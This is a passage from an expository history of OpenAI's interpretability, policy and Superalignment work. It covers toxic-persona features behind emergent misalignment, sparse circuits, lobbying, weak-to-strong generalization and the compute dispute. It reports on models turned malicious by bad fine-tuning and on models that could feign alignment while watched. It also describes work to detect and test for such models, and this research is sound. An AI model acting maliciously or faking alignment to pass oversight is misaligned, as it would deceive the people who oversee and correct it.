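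To find the cause, the researchers compared the model before and after this training. From the 2.1 million features in their autoencoder, they picked out 1,000 whose activity had risen. They tested these by "steering", which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, and watching how the answers change. Ten features stood out. Adding the strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it made the badly trained versions behave better.

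This is much better evidence than the neuron explanations of 2023 offered, because the researchers changed the feature and the behaviour changed with it. The finding may also be useful, since the feature could distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes before ordinary testing revealed a problem. The misalignment was also easy to undo in a model trained on insecure code, where further training on 200 harmless examples suppressed it completely.

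The strongest effects came from artificial data full of wrong answers, and the effects were much weaker with text written by people. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* later showed that the toxic persona only partly explained the misalignment, since bad training also weakened some other features, and reactivating these improved the model's behaviour. But the central result has held up elsewhere. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four models from outside OpenAI and traced those features to web pages about villains and domination.

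### Models built to be readable

Olah's group had also suggested training networks that don't mix their features. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this by forcing most of a language model's weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which limited how far a concept could spread.

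The models learned from Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks. One was to close quoted text with the same kind of mark, single or double, that had opened it. The whole circuit for this task has nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the network, an attention head, a component that fetches information from earlier in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The model still did the task when the researchers disabled everything outside the circuit, but performance collapsed when they disabled only the circuit.

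A second circuit determined how many brackets to close at the end of a list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. *Zoom In* had asked for this kind of test, in which researchers use their understanding of a circuit to predict how the model will fail.

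Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Other researchers have since used the models OpenAI released, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually. But sparse models need so much computing power to train and run that Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models. The method was also hard to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Experiments with using a sparse model to interpret an ordinary one were promising but preliminary.

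In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI wrote that reading a model's written reasoning was more immediately useful for spotting deception than reverse-engineering the network, though this method might stop working. It said reverse-engineering could in principle give a fuller explanation but would take much longer.

Dan Mossing, a former neuroscientist who worked on the 2023 neuron paper, leads the interpretability team, according to *Dan Mossing*, an undated profile by the research training programme MATS. Mossing says he prefers simple, practical methods for making models safer. The team was still recruiting in March 2026, when OpenAI advertised in *Researcher, Interpretability* (2026) for someone to develop their own research plan.

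### What Olah's group did at Anthropic

Olah's new group continued its interpretability research during the years when OpenAI's had mostly stopped. In 2022 it published a study of superposition in small models, and in 2023 it used sparse autoencoders to extract features from a small language model. OpenAI's 2024 paper took its baseline design from the 2023 study. Willison (2024) pointed out in *6th June 2024* that Anthropic had announced millions of features from its Claude 3 Sonnet model a few weeks before OpenAI announced its 16 million. In March 2025 the group added to its series of articles, the Transformer Circuits Thread, a method for tracing the steps a model takes to reach an answer. It applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was selling to customers.

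OpenAI was sometimes level with Anthropic or ahead of it. Anthropic's largest autoencoder in 2024 had 34 million features, but only 12 million were alive. OpenAI's had 16 million, of which about 15 million were alive. In 2025 a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme dropped a project on misaligned personas after learning that OpenAI had done similar work, according to *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025).

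OpenAI could use Anthropic's methods because Anthropic published them, so it lost less knowledge in the split than one might infer from the gap in its own publications. But it lost about two years of its own research and much of its influence over which questions the field pursued. It also lost people who might have returned to the subject. Carter co-wrote Anthropic's 2023 autoencoder study, and Wu, who had helped restart the work at OpenAI, later joined Anthropic too.

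## Policy research and government relations after Jack Clark

Jack Clark led both policy research and public policy at OpenAI, and the company divided his job when he left for Anthropic. Miles Brundage, who was already on staff, came to lead policy research, and Anna Makanju, hired in 2021, took over public policy. OpenAI broke up the policy research group in October 2024, while the public policy side kept growing.

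### One team under Clark

The policy team's best-known work under Clark concerned GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but held back the full version because staff feared that people would use it to produce misleading text cheaply. It released increasingly large versions over nine months while the team worked with outside researchers to study how convincing readers found the text and how well software could detect it. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers thought the company had exaggerated the danger, but policy staff had clearly influenced when the model came out.

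Clark also represented OpenAI to legislators, and in June 2019 he testified at a House Intelligence Committee hearing on deepfakes. Brundage, then a research scientist on the team, led a 2020 report, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, about how outsiders could check AI companies' claims. Its recommendations included red teaming and third-party audits.

When one director ran both policy research and government relations, research could reach legislators quickly. But the person who needed officials' goodwill also had a say over research that might embarrass the company. Separating the jobs should, in principle, have given the researchers more independence.

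### Brundage and Makanju

Brundage lists three successive positions at OpenAI between 2018 and 2024: research scientist on the Policy team, head of Policy Research, and senior advisor for AGI Readiness. He doesn't give dates for the promotions. An unsourced online profile, *Miles Brundage*, says he became head of Policy Research in January 2021, which would fit Clark's departure. But it also says he kept that title until he left, which contradicts his own list, so the date is plausible at best.

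Makanju had a different background. According to Stanford Law School's *Anna Makanju*, she had been Russia director at the National Security Council and a special adviser to Joe Biden when he was vice president. She joined Facebook in 2018 to work on its election interference and content policies, and moved to OpenAI in 2021 as head of public policy. She then became vice president of global affairs and later vice president of global impact. The Obama Foundation's *Anna Makanju* describes the global affairs job as leading OpenAI's policy and engagement strategy.

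According to OpenAI's undated job advertisement *Researcher, Economic Impacts*, Policy Research took a "research-first approach", ran its own forecasts and experiments, and worked with the separate public policy teams to evaluate existing policies and draft new ones.

### Governance, Futures and red teaming

By 2022, within two years of Clark's departure, OpenAI's 15 or so policy researchers included a Governance team that advised the company's leaders and focused on strategy for avoiding existential risk, according to *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*. Howie Lempel reported that Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo had joined a Futures sub-team, which Ngo apparently led. Ngo had worked on AI safety at DeepMind, and Kokotajlo was known for *What 2026 Looks Like*, his 2021 year-by-year forecast of AI progress.

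The group's work on product releases is easier to trace publicly than its advice to executives. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage credits his teams with starting the company's external red teaming programme and driving its first several system cards, which are documents published with a model that describe its risks and how the developer tested for them.

The DALL·E 2 system card, published in April 2022, explained that users could get around a ban on violent images by asking for "red liquid" instead of blood. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts look for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4, which it released in March 2023.

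The GPT-4 card also described a forecasting exercise that shows the limits of the group's influence. OpenAI worried that releasing the model would lead competitors to rush and cut corners on safety, so it asked expert forecasters what would reduce that risk. They suggested waiting another six months and publicising the release more quietly. OpenAI released the model without the extra wait and published the advice alongside it. Its reasons for holding back GPT-2 in 2019 had been no stronger, but at that time it had no customers waiting and no major investor building the model into a search engine.

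### Which jobs language models could affect

The group's most widely cited study is probably *GPTs are GPTs*, published three days after GPT-4's release. Tyna Eloundou and Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI wrote it with Sam Manning of OpenResearch, a nonprofit, and Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania. The study estimates how much of Americans' work language models could speed up.

They started with a US government database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into some 19,000 tasks. Human annotators and GPT-4 separately sorted the tasks into three groups:

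- **Directly exposed:** a language model alone could at least halve the time the task takes, with no loss of quality.
- **Exposed with software:** the model could do this only with additional software built around it.
- **Not exposed:** neither would save that much time.

The researchers then calculated an exposure score for each occupation. Their middle estimate was

exposure = E₁ + 0.5 × E₂

where E₁ is the share of tasks that are directly exposed and E₂ is the share exposed with software. Take an imaginary job with ten equally important tasks, of which two are directly exposed and four are exposed with software. Its score is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Leaving out the software would give 0.2, and counting it fully would give 0.6.

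On the middle estimate, about 80 percent of US workers were in occupations where at least a tenth of tasks were exposed, and about 19 percent were in occupations where at least half were. Better-paid jobs tended to be more exposed, unlike in many earlier waves of automation.

The study was not designed to predict whether halving the time a task takes would cost someone a job or let the same person do more, though its figures are often mistaken for a forecast of job losses. It also included no timetable for adoption. The annotators mostly lacked experience of the jobs they judged, and dividing a job into tasks can miss the work of coordinating them.

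OpenAI wanted this kind of research to affect its own decisions. In a call for outside research on economic impacts, it said the results could inform how it designed and deployed models and what governments did. It also said it needed to study current models to judge whether releasing more capable ones would be safe. In the job advertisement, OpenAI went further and asked for research on how the speed, order and pricing of releases could reduce the risk of inequality. But it is hard to point to a release that OpenAI delayed or repriced for this reason. The study had more visible influence outside the company, where economists adopted its exposure scores.

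### Automated propaganda and control of computing power

In January 2023 Girish Sastry of OpenAI and five co-authors, mostly from Georgetown University and the Stanford Internet Observatory, published *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. It grew out of an October 2021 workshop with 30 specialists in disinformation, machine learning and policy. The authors considered how language models might change three things:

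1. **Who runs campaigns.** Cheaper writing could bring in new propagandists, including firms that work for hire.
2. **How they operate.** Campaigns could grow larger, and a propagandist could use chatbots to argue with people individually.
3. **What they publish.** Messages could be more persuasive and better suited to their audience. They could also be harder to detect, since a model can reword a message endlessly and investigators often look for copied text.

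The paper then considers possible interventions in how models are built, who can access them, how their output spreads and whether readers believe it. It assesses each measure's feasibility, likely effect and possible harms, and finds no complete solution. For example, if one company restricts its model, a propagandist can switch to one that anyone can download. The paper relies on expert judgment, so it is better evidence of what could happen than of how likely it is.

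This work was more closely connected to OpenAI's practice. The company was already policing influence operations on its API, and from 2024 it published reports on campaigns it had caught using its products. The paper had recommended that AI companies cooperate with social media platforms, which can see how a campaign spreads in ways a model's developer can't. OpenAI had its own reasons to watch for propaganda, so the paper may have shaped those efforts without causing them.

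*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, from February 2024, was more awkward for an AI company. Its 19 authors, listed by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, included Sastry, Brundage and Ngo. They argued that computing hardware is a good target for AI policy because governments can detect it, count it and deny people access to it, and because very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Governments could use oversight of hardware to see who is building powerful systems, direct resources towards beneficial uses and enforce rules. Brundage later suggested an international veto over very large uses of computing power, which would also bind OpenAI, though he thought it might be hard to put into practice. The paper is evidence that, at least until early 2024, OpenAI's researchers could publish ideas that might be inconvenient for their employer.

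### The end of AGI Readiness

By 2024 Brundage's group had become the AGI Readiness team, and he was advising OpenAI's executives and board. He asked whether OpenAI was prepared to handle increasingly powerful AI and whether the rest of the world was prepared to manage it, possibly by regulating OpenAI. On 23 October he announced that he would leave two days later. He said that neither OpenAI nor the world was ready, though he added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this and that no rival was ready either.

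Fortune reported that Brundage said OpenAI had placed increasingly restrictive limits on his published research. His own account was milder. He wrote that the company was now so prominent, and so many people reviewed its publications from different angles, that he could not publish on everything he thought important. He considered some limits reasonable and had helped write several versions of the rules, but "for me the constraints have become too much". He also wanted to be less biased, and to be seen that way, when he commented on an industry that had money at stake, and he had already told the executives and the board most of what he thought OpenAI needed to do.

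OpenAI offered his next project funding, API credits and early access to models, without asking to review the project's publications. The offer makes a simple story of censorship less convincing, but it also means that OpenAI was willing to let him publish without review as an outside critic, a freedom he had lacked as its head of policy research.

OpenAI had already begun breaking up AGI Readiness when Brundage announced his departure. On 22 October, OpenAI (2024) named Ronnie Chatterji, a Duke University professor who had coordinated US semiconductor policy at the White House, as its first chief economist. The Economic Research team, led by Mishkin, had until recently belonged to AGI Readiness and now moved under Chatterji. OpenAI distributed the remaining staff among other teams. Brundage worked on transferring some projects to Josh Achiam, who was building a team called Mission Alignment.

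Rosie Campbell left a few weeks later. She had worked with Brundage on tests for dangerous capabilities, the governance of AI agents and whether AI systems might be sentient. In a farewell to colleagues, she thanked OpenAI for supporting "neglected, slightly weird" policy research, but said she could no longer see a place to do it there. Her message is the clearest evidence that the reorganisation ended some of the work instead of just moving it. The economists kept a team and gained a prominent leader, but research on stranger and more distant questions had no obvious new team.

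### More lobbyists, and a dispute over research

OpenAI's government relations team grew. Chris Lehane, a former Clinton White House aide and Airbnb policy chief, joined OpenAI in April 2024 and became vice president of global policy, as Binu Mathew reported in *OpenAI names political veteran Lehane as head of global policy*. He has since been promoted to chief global affairs officer. In January 2026 Ann O'Leary, former chief of staff to California's governor, took over as vice president of global policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026). In September Lehane's team hired three more people to work on state policy.

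OpenAI spent $1 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, its highest total until then, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). It spent $1.2 million in the second, according to Quartz (2026). Its first-half spending was nearly double that of a year earlier. In the third quarter, combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia rose another 22 percent, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

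Anthropic, which Clark helped to found, spent more on lobbying than OpenAI in both of the first two quarters, at $1.6 million and $1.97 million. Its lobbying also grew as governments took more interest in AI, so the growth in OpenAI's lobbying is by itself weak evidence about OpenAI's values.

OpenAI's lobbying also appears to be effective. In August 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety duties on the largest AI developers, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month. By 2026 Lehane was promoting what he calls "reverse federalism", in which large states pass similar laws and so create a national standard without Congress. OpenAI had influenced transparency laws in California and New York, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026).

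The evidence that research became less independent is weaker but not negligible. In the spring of 2026 the journalist Jasmine Sun reported in the New York Times that Lehane had killed or sidelined several internal studies. The studies covered AI's environmental effects, differences in ChatGPT use between men and women and between urban and rural users, ChatGPT's influence on career choices, and long-run economic forecasts. Kyle Saunders summarises Sun's report in *AI Politics 13*. Her sources for this were anonymous. By one account, OpenAI's policy was not to publish research about a problem until it had a solution.

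Lehane told Sun, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics". That is a defensible reason to avoid long-run forecasts, which rest on very little data, but a study of who uses ChatGPT is already highly applied. Kyle Saunders goes further and treats the episode as suppression, though he acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI knows what the studies would have found. Dropping a project early is also different from withholding a finished result, and the public evidence does not always show which happened.

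OpenAI has continued to publish research on related subjects. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 paper by its economists and academic colleagues, found that people with typically feminine names had risen from 37 percent to about half of identifiable users. The paper shows that OpenAI did not forbid research on the subject, though the finding was also good news for the company. OpenAI says its part-time economists in residence lead their own work. A research scientist, Adrien Ecoffet, led the company's 2026 paper on industrial policy, according to The Deep View's *Inside OpenAI's case for an AI New Deal*. The paper proposed a public wealth fund and a 32-hour week, but a spokesperson gave no examples when asked which actual legislation OpenAI supported.

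OpenAI's lobbying grew, but it is not established that its policy research became less independent. Brundage's complaint, Campbell's departure and Sun's report, which involve different people at different times, all suggest that researchers lost freedom to choose their subjects or to publish. However, the research was never fully independent, and nobody has published a count of projects proposed, stopped and released that would measure the change. The evidence is strongest for research on harms that OpenAI has no ready answer to, which a company also has the most reason to keep quiet about.

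### Who does the work in 2026

| Work | In 2022 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy for very advanced AI | Governance and Futures sub-teams | Strategic Futures, led by Dean Ball |
| Economic effects | Policy Research | Economic Research, under Ronnie Chatterji |
| Dealings with governments | Public policy, under Anna Makanju | Global Affairs, under Chris Lehane |

Strategic Futures is the closest successor to Brundage's group. Ball, who helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy and often criticised both government and industry, took charge of the new team in July 2026, as reported in Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). In *That Untravell'd World* (2026), he said the team would cover catastrophic risk, self-improving AI, effects on jobs and the relationship between AI companies and governments, working on both proposed laws and OpenAI's internal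 rules. Brundage's teams had covered largely the same subjects before OpenAI broke them up.

Ball reports to Jason Kwon, now chief strategy officer, rather than to Lehane. But OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Program Manager, Strategic Futures*, which calls the team an internal think tank, lists the position under Global Affairs. Research and lobbying therefore look less clearly separated than they did in 2022.

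The team's central concern is that AI could concentrate power. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), the first post on its blog, Ball argued that rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate. If machines can fight, administer and produce most of the wealth, rulers may no longer need to bargain with the public, even if elections continue. He did not want any single company to control the economy, but he thought that spreading the technology as widely as possible would also be dangerous if it let any individual kill thousands. The blog was originally called AI Futures, but Ball's team renamed it to avoid confusion with the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit now run by Kokotajlo, a former member of OpenAI's Futures sub-team.

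Ball made independence a condition of taking the job. OpenAI can't approve or edit his newsletter, his posts on X or his forthcoming book, though he may have to stay silent about lawsuits and confidential plans. This is a stronger public guarantee than Brundage described having, but it protects Ball's personal writing, and he did not say that it extends to his team's research. Posts on the team's blog carry a notice that they express their authors' views, which allows disagreement with the company but doesn't establish who decides what is published.

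Some of the remaining work has moved outside the company. The OpenAI Foundation is recruiting a head for an economics laboratory, according to its *Head of Econ Lab*. Brundage now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes third-party audits of the most advanced AI, according to CNAS's *Dr. Miles Brundage*. He recommended such audits in 2020, while still on Clark's team.

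## The Superalignment team and the end of the rebuilt group

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. Its goal was to work out within four years how to align AI much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Ten months later both men resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team.

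### A plan with a deadline

After ChatGPT took off, improving RLHF for products became too big a job for the alignment team. Leike told Daniel Filan, host of an AI safety podcast, that practical alignment had moved to other teams, where probably more than a hundred people now worked on it. The work on scalable alignment became the Superalignment team. Leike tweeted that most of the previous alignment team had joined it, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The new team had about 20 people, and he expected it to have perhaps 30 by the end of the year and probably no more than 100 within the project's four years.

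The announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), warned that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction, and admitted that the company had no way to control it. RLHF would not be enough, because it relies on people being able to judge what a model does. The remedy was the one Leike had proposed in 2022: build an AI that does alignment research about as well as a person, run it on a vast scale, and let it help align its successors. OpenAI now divided the work of aligning that first automated researcher into three parts:

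1. To train it, AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems. Researchers would also study how a model applies what it has learned to tasks that nobody can check.
2. To validate it, automated searches would look for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the network.
3. To test the whole process, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods caught them.

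The last part responded to critics of the 2022 plan, who had asked how anyone would detect a model that behaved well only because people were watching. Leike described the same problem to Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, saying that an aligned system and one only pretending to be aligned look identical while people are watching. He wanted to keep the methods for training a model strictly separate from those for checking it, because a model trained on the test will pass whether or not it is aligned.

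Leike gave Filan a rough timetable in which the team should know by mid-2025 which techniques would work and should have mostly finished the automated researcher by mid-2026, leaving a year to use it on superintelligence. The team had already tried GPT-4 for this kind of work and found that it wasn't smart enough to be useful. Leike said the team would have to tell the public if it missed the goal. He put the chance that some version of the plan would eventually work at 85 percent, up from 60 percent a year earlier. Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that gave 15 percent, but that was for success within four years, a much harder target.

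Filan also objected that a machine capable of original alignment research sounds dangerous, because it has to be creative, good at planning and very good at thinking about how AI goes wrong. He asked what would be left for it to solve if OpenAI already knew how to make it safe. Leike answered that the machine could do small, separate jobs, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment, without any long-term goals. OpenAI could also make it less capable, because it wouldn't have to compete with other chatbots. Filan replied that choosing the next experiment well requires a view of the whole project. Leike thought people could supply the broad goals and judge whether each suggestion looked promising. That may be right, but it again depends on people recognising good ideas, which was the most disputed assumption in the 2022 plan.

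### Weak teachers and strong students

The team published its main experiment in December 2023. Leike's group had previously tried to improve human judges by giving them critiques or sources to check. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) instead assumed that the judge would stay weak and tested how much a far stronger model could still learn from it.

This was a change of direction for Leike, who told Filan that he had originally hoped not to rely on models generalising to unfamiliar kinds of task, because neural networks did it unreliably and nobody understood it well. But Sutskever kept asking about it, and Collin Burns led a new group to study it.

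In 2023 nobody could run the real experiment, in which people supervise a model smarter than themselves. The researchers put a small model in the place of the people:

1. They trained a small, weak model on correct answers, then had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained a large, strong model on those labels.
3. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on the correct answers. Its score, the "ceiling", showed what the strong model could do with perfect supervision.

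The strong student might copy its teacher, including the teacher's mistakes. The researchers hoped it wouldn't, because a strong model may already be able to do the task from its earlier training on text. For example, a model that can write complicated code can probably judge, to some degree, whether the code does what the user asked. In that case the labels only have to indicate which of its abilities to use.

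To measure success, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60 percent of questions right and the strong model trained on correct answers gets 90 percent, a gap of 30 points. If the student trained on the teacher's labels gets 75 percent, it has recovered 15 of those points, so the PGR is 0.5. The PGR would be 0 if the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 if it reached 90 percent.

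The first tests used 22 standard sets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the mood of a text. The researchers converted them into questions with two possible answers. When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half the gap. With the weakest teachers, the median was closer to a quarter. The team then added a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels. This raised that median to nearly 80 percent. In the invented example, that student would score 84.

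On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40 percent of the gap when the teacher was only somewhat weaker, but almost nothing when it was very weak. Training in stages, with each model teaching a slightly stronger one, improved the chess results. Alignment researchers had long hoped to work up to superhuman systems this way, but the method helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

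Reward modelling was the most important test, because the reward model is the part of RLHF that learns what people want. The student had to predict which of two ChatGPT answers a person would prefer. It usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20, or a score of 63 to 66 in the invented example. First training the student on the text of the conversations, without the human preferences, raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF in its simple form would probably work poorly on superhuman models.

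Part of the trouble was that students learned their teachers' mistakes. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have helped, but finding the peak required the correct answers, which nobody would have in the real case. More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones did.

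The experiment may also have been too easy. The strong models had learned from text written by people, so they had probably seen human-level answers to similar questions. No such text exists for knowledge that people don't have. Large language models also get far more practice imitating humans than imitating small models, so a superhuman model might copy its human supervisors' errors much more readily than the strong models copied those of their weak supervisors. The researchers acknowledged both problems and called their methods proofs of concept.

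Later theoretical work supports this caution. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the main limits are the quality of the weak teacher and the training objective, and advises against training the student for too long. It also proves that, for some kinds of prediction and under certain assumptions, a student can beat its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

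The paper introduced an experiment that anyone with a small model and a large one could repeat, a good result for a few months' work. It did not produce a method that OpenAI could rely on to align its next model, and the team's more ambitious ideas needed far more computing power.

### What 20 percent meant

OpenAI's announcement worded the promise in two ways that left much unspecified. Near the top, OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date to this effort". Further down, it spread the 20 percent "over the next four years" and directed it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment".

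The phrase "secured to date" fixed the pledge at its July 2023 amount. Leike told Wiblin that the phrase covered all the computing power OpenAI had access to or had ordered. The pledge was potentially worth more than $1 billion, according to the New Yorker passages that Zvi quotes, but it would not grow with the company. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power, the pledge would be 20. If the total then doubled every year, those 20 units would be 5 percent of it after two years and just over 1 percent after four.

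The timing was just as vague. According to one source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the rest in the final year.

The team itself was not certain to get the computing power. Leike told Wiblin in 2023 that the computing power was for the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". If his researchers found a method that worked, another team with more experience of scaling up might use much of it.

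In 2024 OpenAI received a letter, published by Senator Schatz's office, asking how it would dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research, or what share it was providing instead. NDTV reported that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise and spend the 20 percent on safety-related research over several years. Altman then wrote in a post, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, that the 20 percent was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

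OpenAI had said from the start that it expected many teams to contribute, which supports Altman's account of who would receive the computing power. But he also changed its purpose. The 2023 announcement promised it for aligning superintelligence, and described work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as additional. Under Altman's wording, OpenAI could count ordinary product testing towards the 20 percent.

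### What the team received

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never got close to 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its share came through the company's regular budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

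In passages that Zvi quotes from an April 2026 New Yorker article, four people who worked on the Superalignment team or closely with it said that it had between 1 and 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power. A researcher on the team said that most of that computing power was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes that belief but does not address the figure of 1 to 2 percent in the denial as quoted.

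Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company, but two sets of reporters heard much the same thing two years apart, and Leike complained publicly. The percentages are hard to compare because the New Yorker's sources measured against the company's total, while the pledge was a share of what OpenAI had in July 2023. A team of 20 may also have had little use for so much hardware in its first months. Leike said in the summer of 2023 that none of the existing methods was ready to run at scale and that his team still had to learn how to use the computing power wisely.

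Managers kept refusing the team's requests for more compute even though it had found uses for it. A plan to deliver most of the promised compute in later years could explain a small initial allocation, but not these repeated refusals. Leike had told Wiblin he was "pretty confident" that a good plan would get him even more than the 20 percent. According to the New Yorker, when he complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

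If that account is right, OpenAI had attracted and kept researchers with a promise that its chief technology officer did not believe in. Leike told the New Yorker that the effort was "a pretty effective retention tool". The company had reason to want one because, two and a half years earlier, it had lost much of its senior safety staff to the group that founded Anthropic, a competitor that was now doing similar research.

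### From the board crisis to the dissolution

Sutskever had come to believe that Altman should not run OpenAI, and he collected about seventy pages of Slack messages to make the case to his fellow directors. On 17 November 2023 the board voted to fire Altman, and Sutskever gave him the news. The staff rebelled, and Sutskever said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the firing. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board along with several directors who had voted with him.

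Sutskever never came back to work, according to Kahn's sources. They said he had no access to the Superalignment team's work after Thanksgiving and played no part in directing it, although some reports said he was still leading the team remotely. That left Leike to run it without the one person with enough influence in the company to win arguments over computing power.

There was also friction between Leike and Altman. In February 2024, many employees first learned from the Wall Street Journal of Altman's idea for a chip venture that would need $5 trillion to $7 trillion. Altman insisted at an internal meeting that he had "looped in" the safety teams. Leike wrote urging him not to suggest falsely that the teams had approved.

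William Saunders, who had managed the interpretability team, left in February, and Daniel Kokotajlo, of the governance staff, left in April. Hetzner (2024) noted in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* that OpenAI had reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking information. Pavel Izmailov, second author of the weak-to-strong paper, was also gone by mid-May. A commenter on the forum thread *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* counted four of the paper's twelve authors, including Leike and Sutskever, among those who had left.

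Sutskever and Leike resigned on 14 May, a day after OpenAI presented GPT-4o. Sutskever announced his departure first, in a friendly statement saying he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". The statement is weak evidence about his reasons for leaving, though Hetzner took it to suggest that safety was not one of them. Sutskever had raised concerns with the board six months earlier, and departing staff faced exit agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. A few hours later, Leike wrote only "I resigned."

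He explained his resignation on 17 May. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, and they had reached "a breaking point". He thought the company should put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, alignment and the effects on society. His team had spent the past few months "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) also quotes him telling the remaining employees that he was "counting on" them to change the culture.

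Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team. Managers told the roughly 25 remaining members that they would move to other groups. But OpenAI said it had started merging the work into its research teams "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If so, OpenAI began breaking up the team while Leike still led it, and his resignation was not the cause.

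Altman wrote that Leike was right that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". In a longer reply, he and Greg Brockman said they were willing to delay releases for safety. They emphasized rigorous testing of models under development and "harmony of safety and capabilities". OpenAI had said something similar when it put Murati in charge of research and product in 2020.

Axios noted that Google and Meta had dispersed their safety staff in similar ways. The companies argue that safety work belongs throughout the organisation, while critics say a separate team is the best way to get it resources and a say in decisions. Superalignment fits the critics' argument poorly, because it was a separate team with two senior leaders and a public promise behind it, yet it still didn't get the resources.

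### Bad design or a lost fight

One explanation for the failure is the way OpenAI had organised alignment work since 2021. Leike took over a research group that could publish, recruit and advise, but had no guaranteed resources and no power over releases. Superalignment was larger and more prominent, but it also lacked both. The other explanation is Sutskever's unsuccessful attempt to remove Altman.

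Five of Kahn's sources said that the trouble over computing power got worse after November 2023, and Leike too wrote of "the past few months". One source disagreed and said the team had faced these problems from the beginning. Both accounts could be true, since a shortage can exist from the start and then get worse. All six sources agreed that the team never came near 20 percent, even when Sutskever was at work and on the board. When Saunders (2024) explained to the US Senate that September why the leaders and many key researchers had resigned, he did not mention the board but said they had struggled to get the resources they needed.

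Forum commenters had a similar argument in May 2024. One thought Superalignment had only ever been for show. Another thought OpenAI had rival factions, one that really wanted the team and one that tolerated it or liked the publicity, and that things might have gone differently if the board had won. The second view fits the evidence better, since Sutskever and Leike staked their reputations on the project and the research was serious. But a board victory would have helped only if the next chief executive had been willing to take chips away from products.

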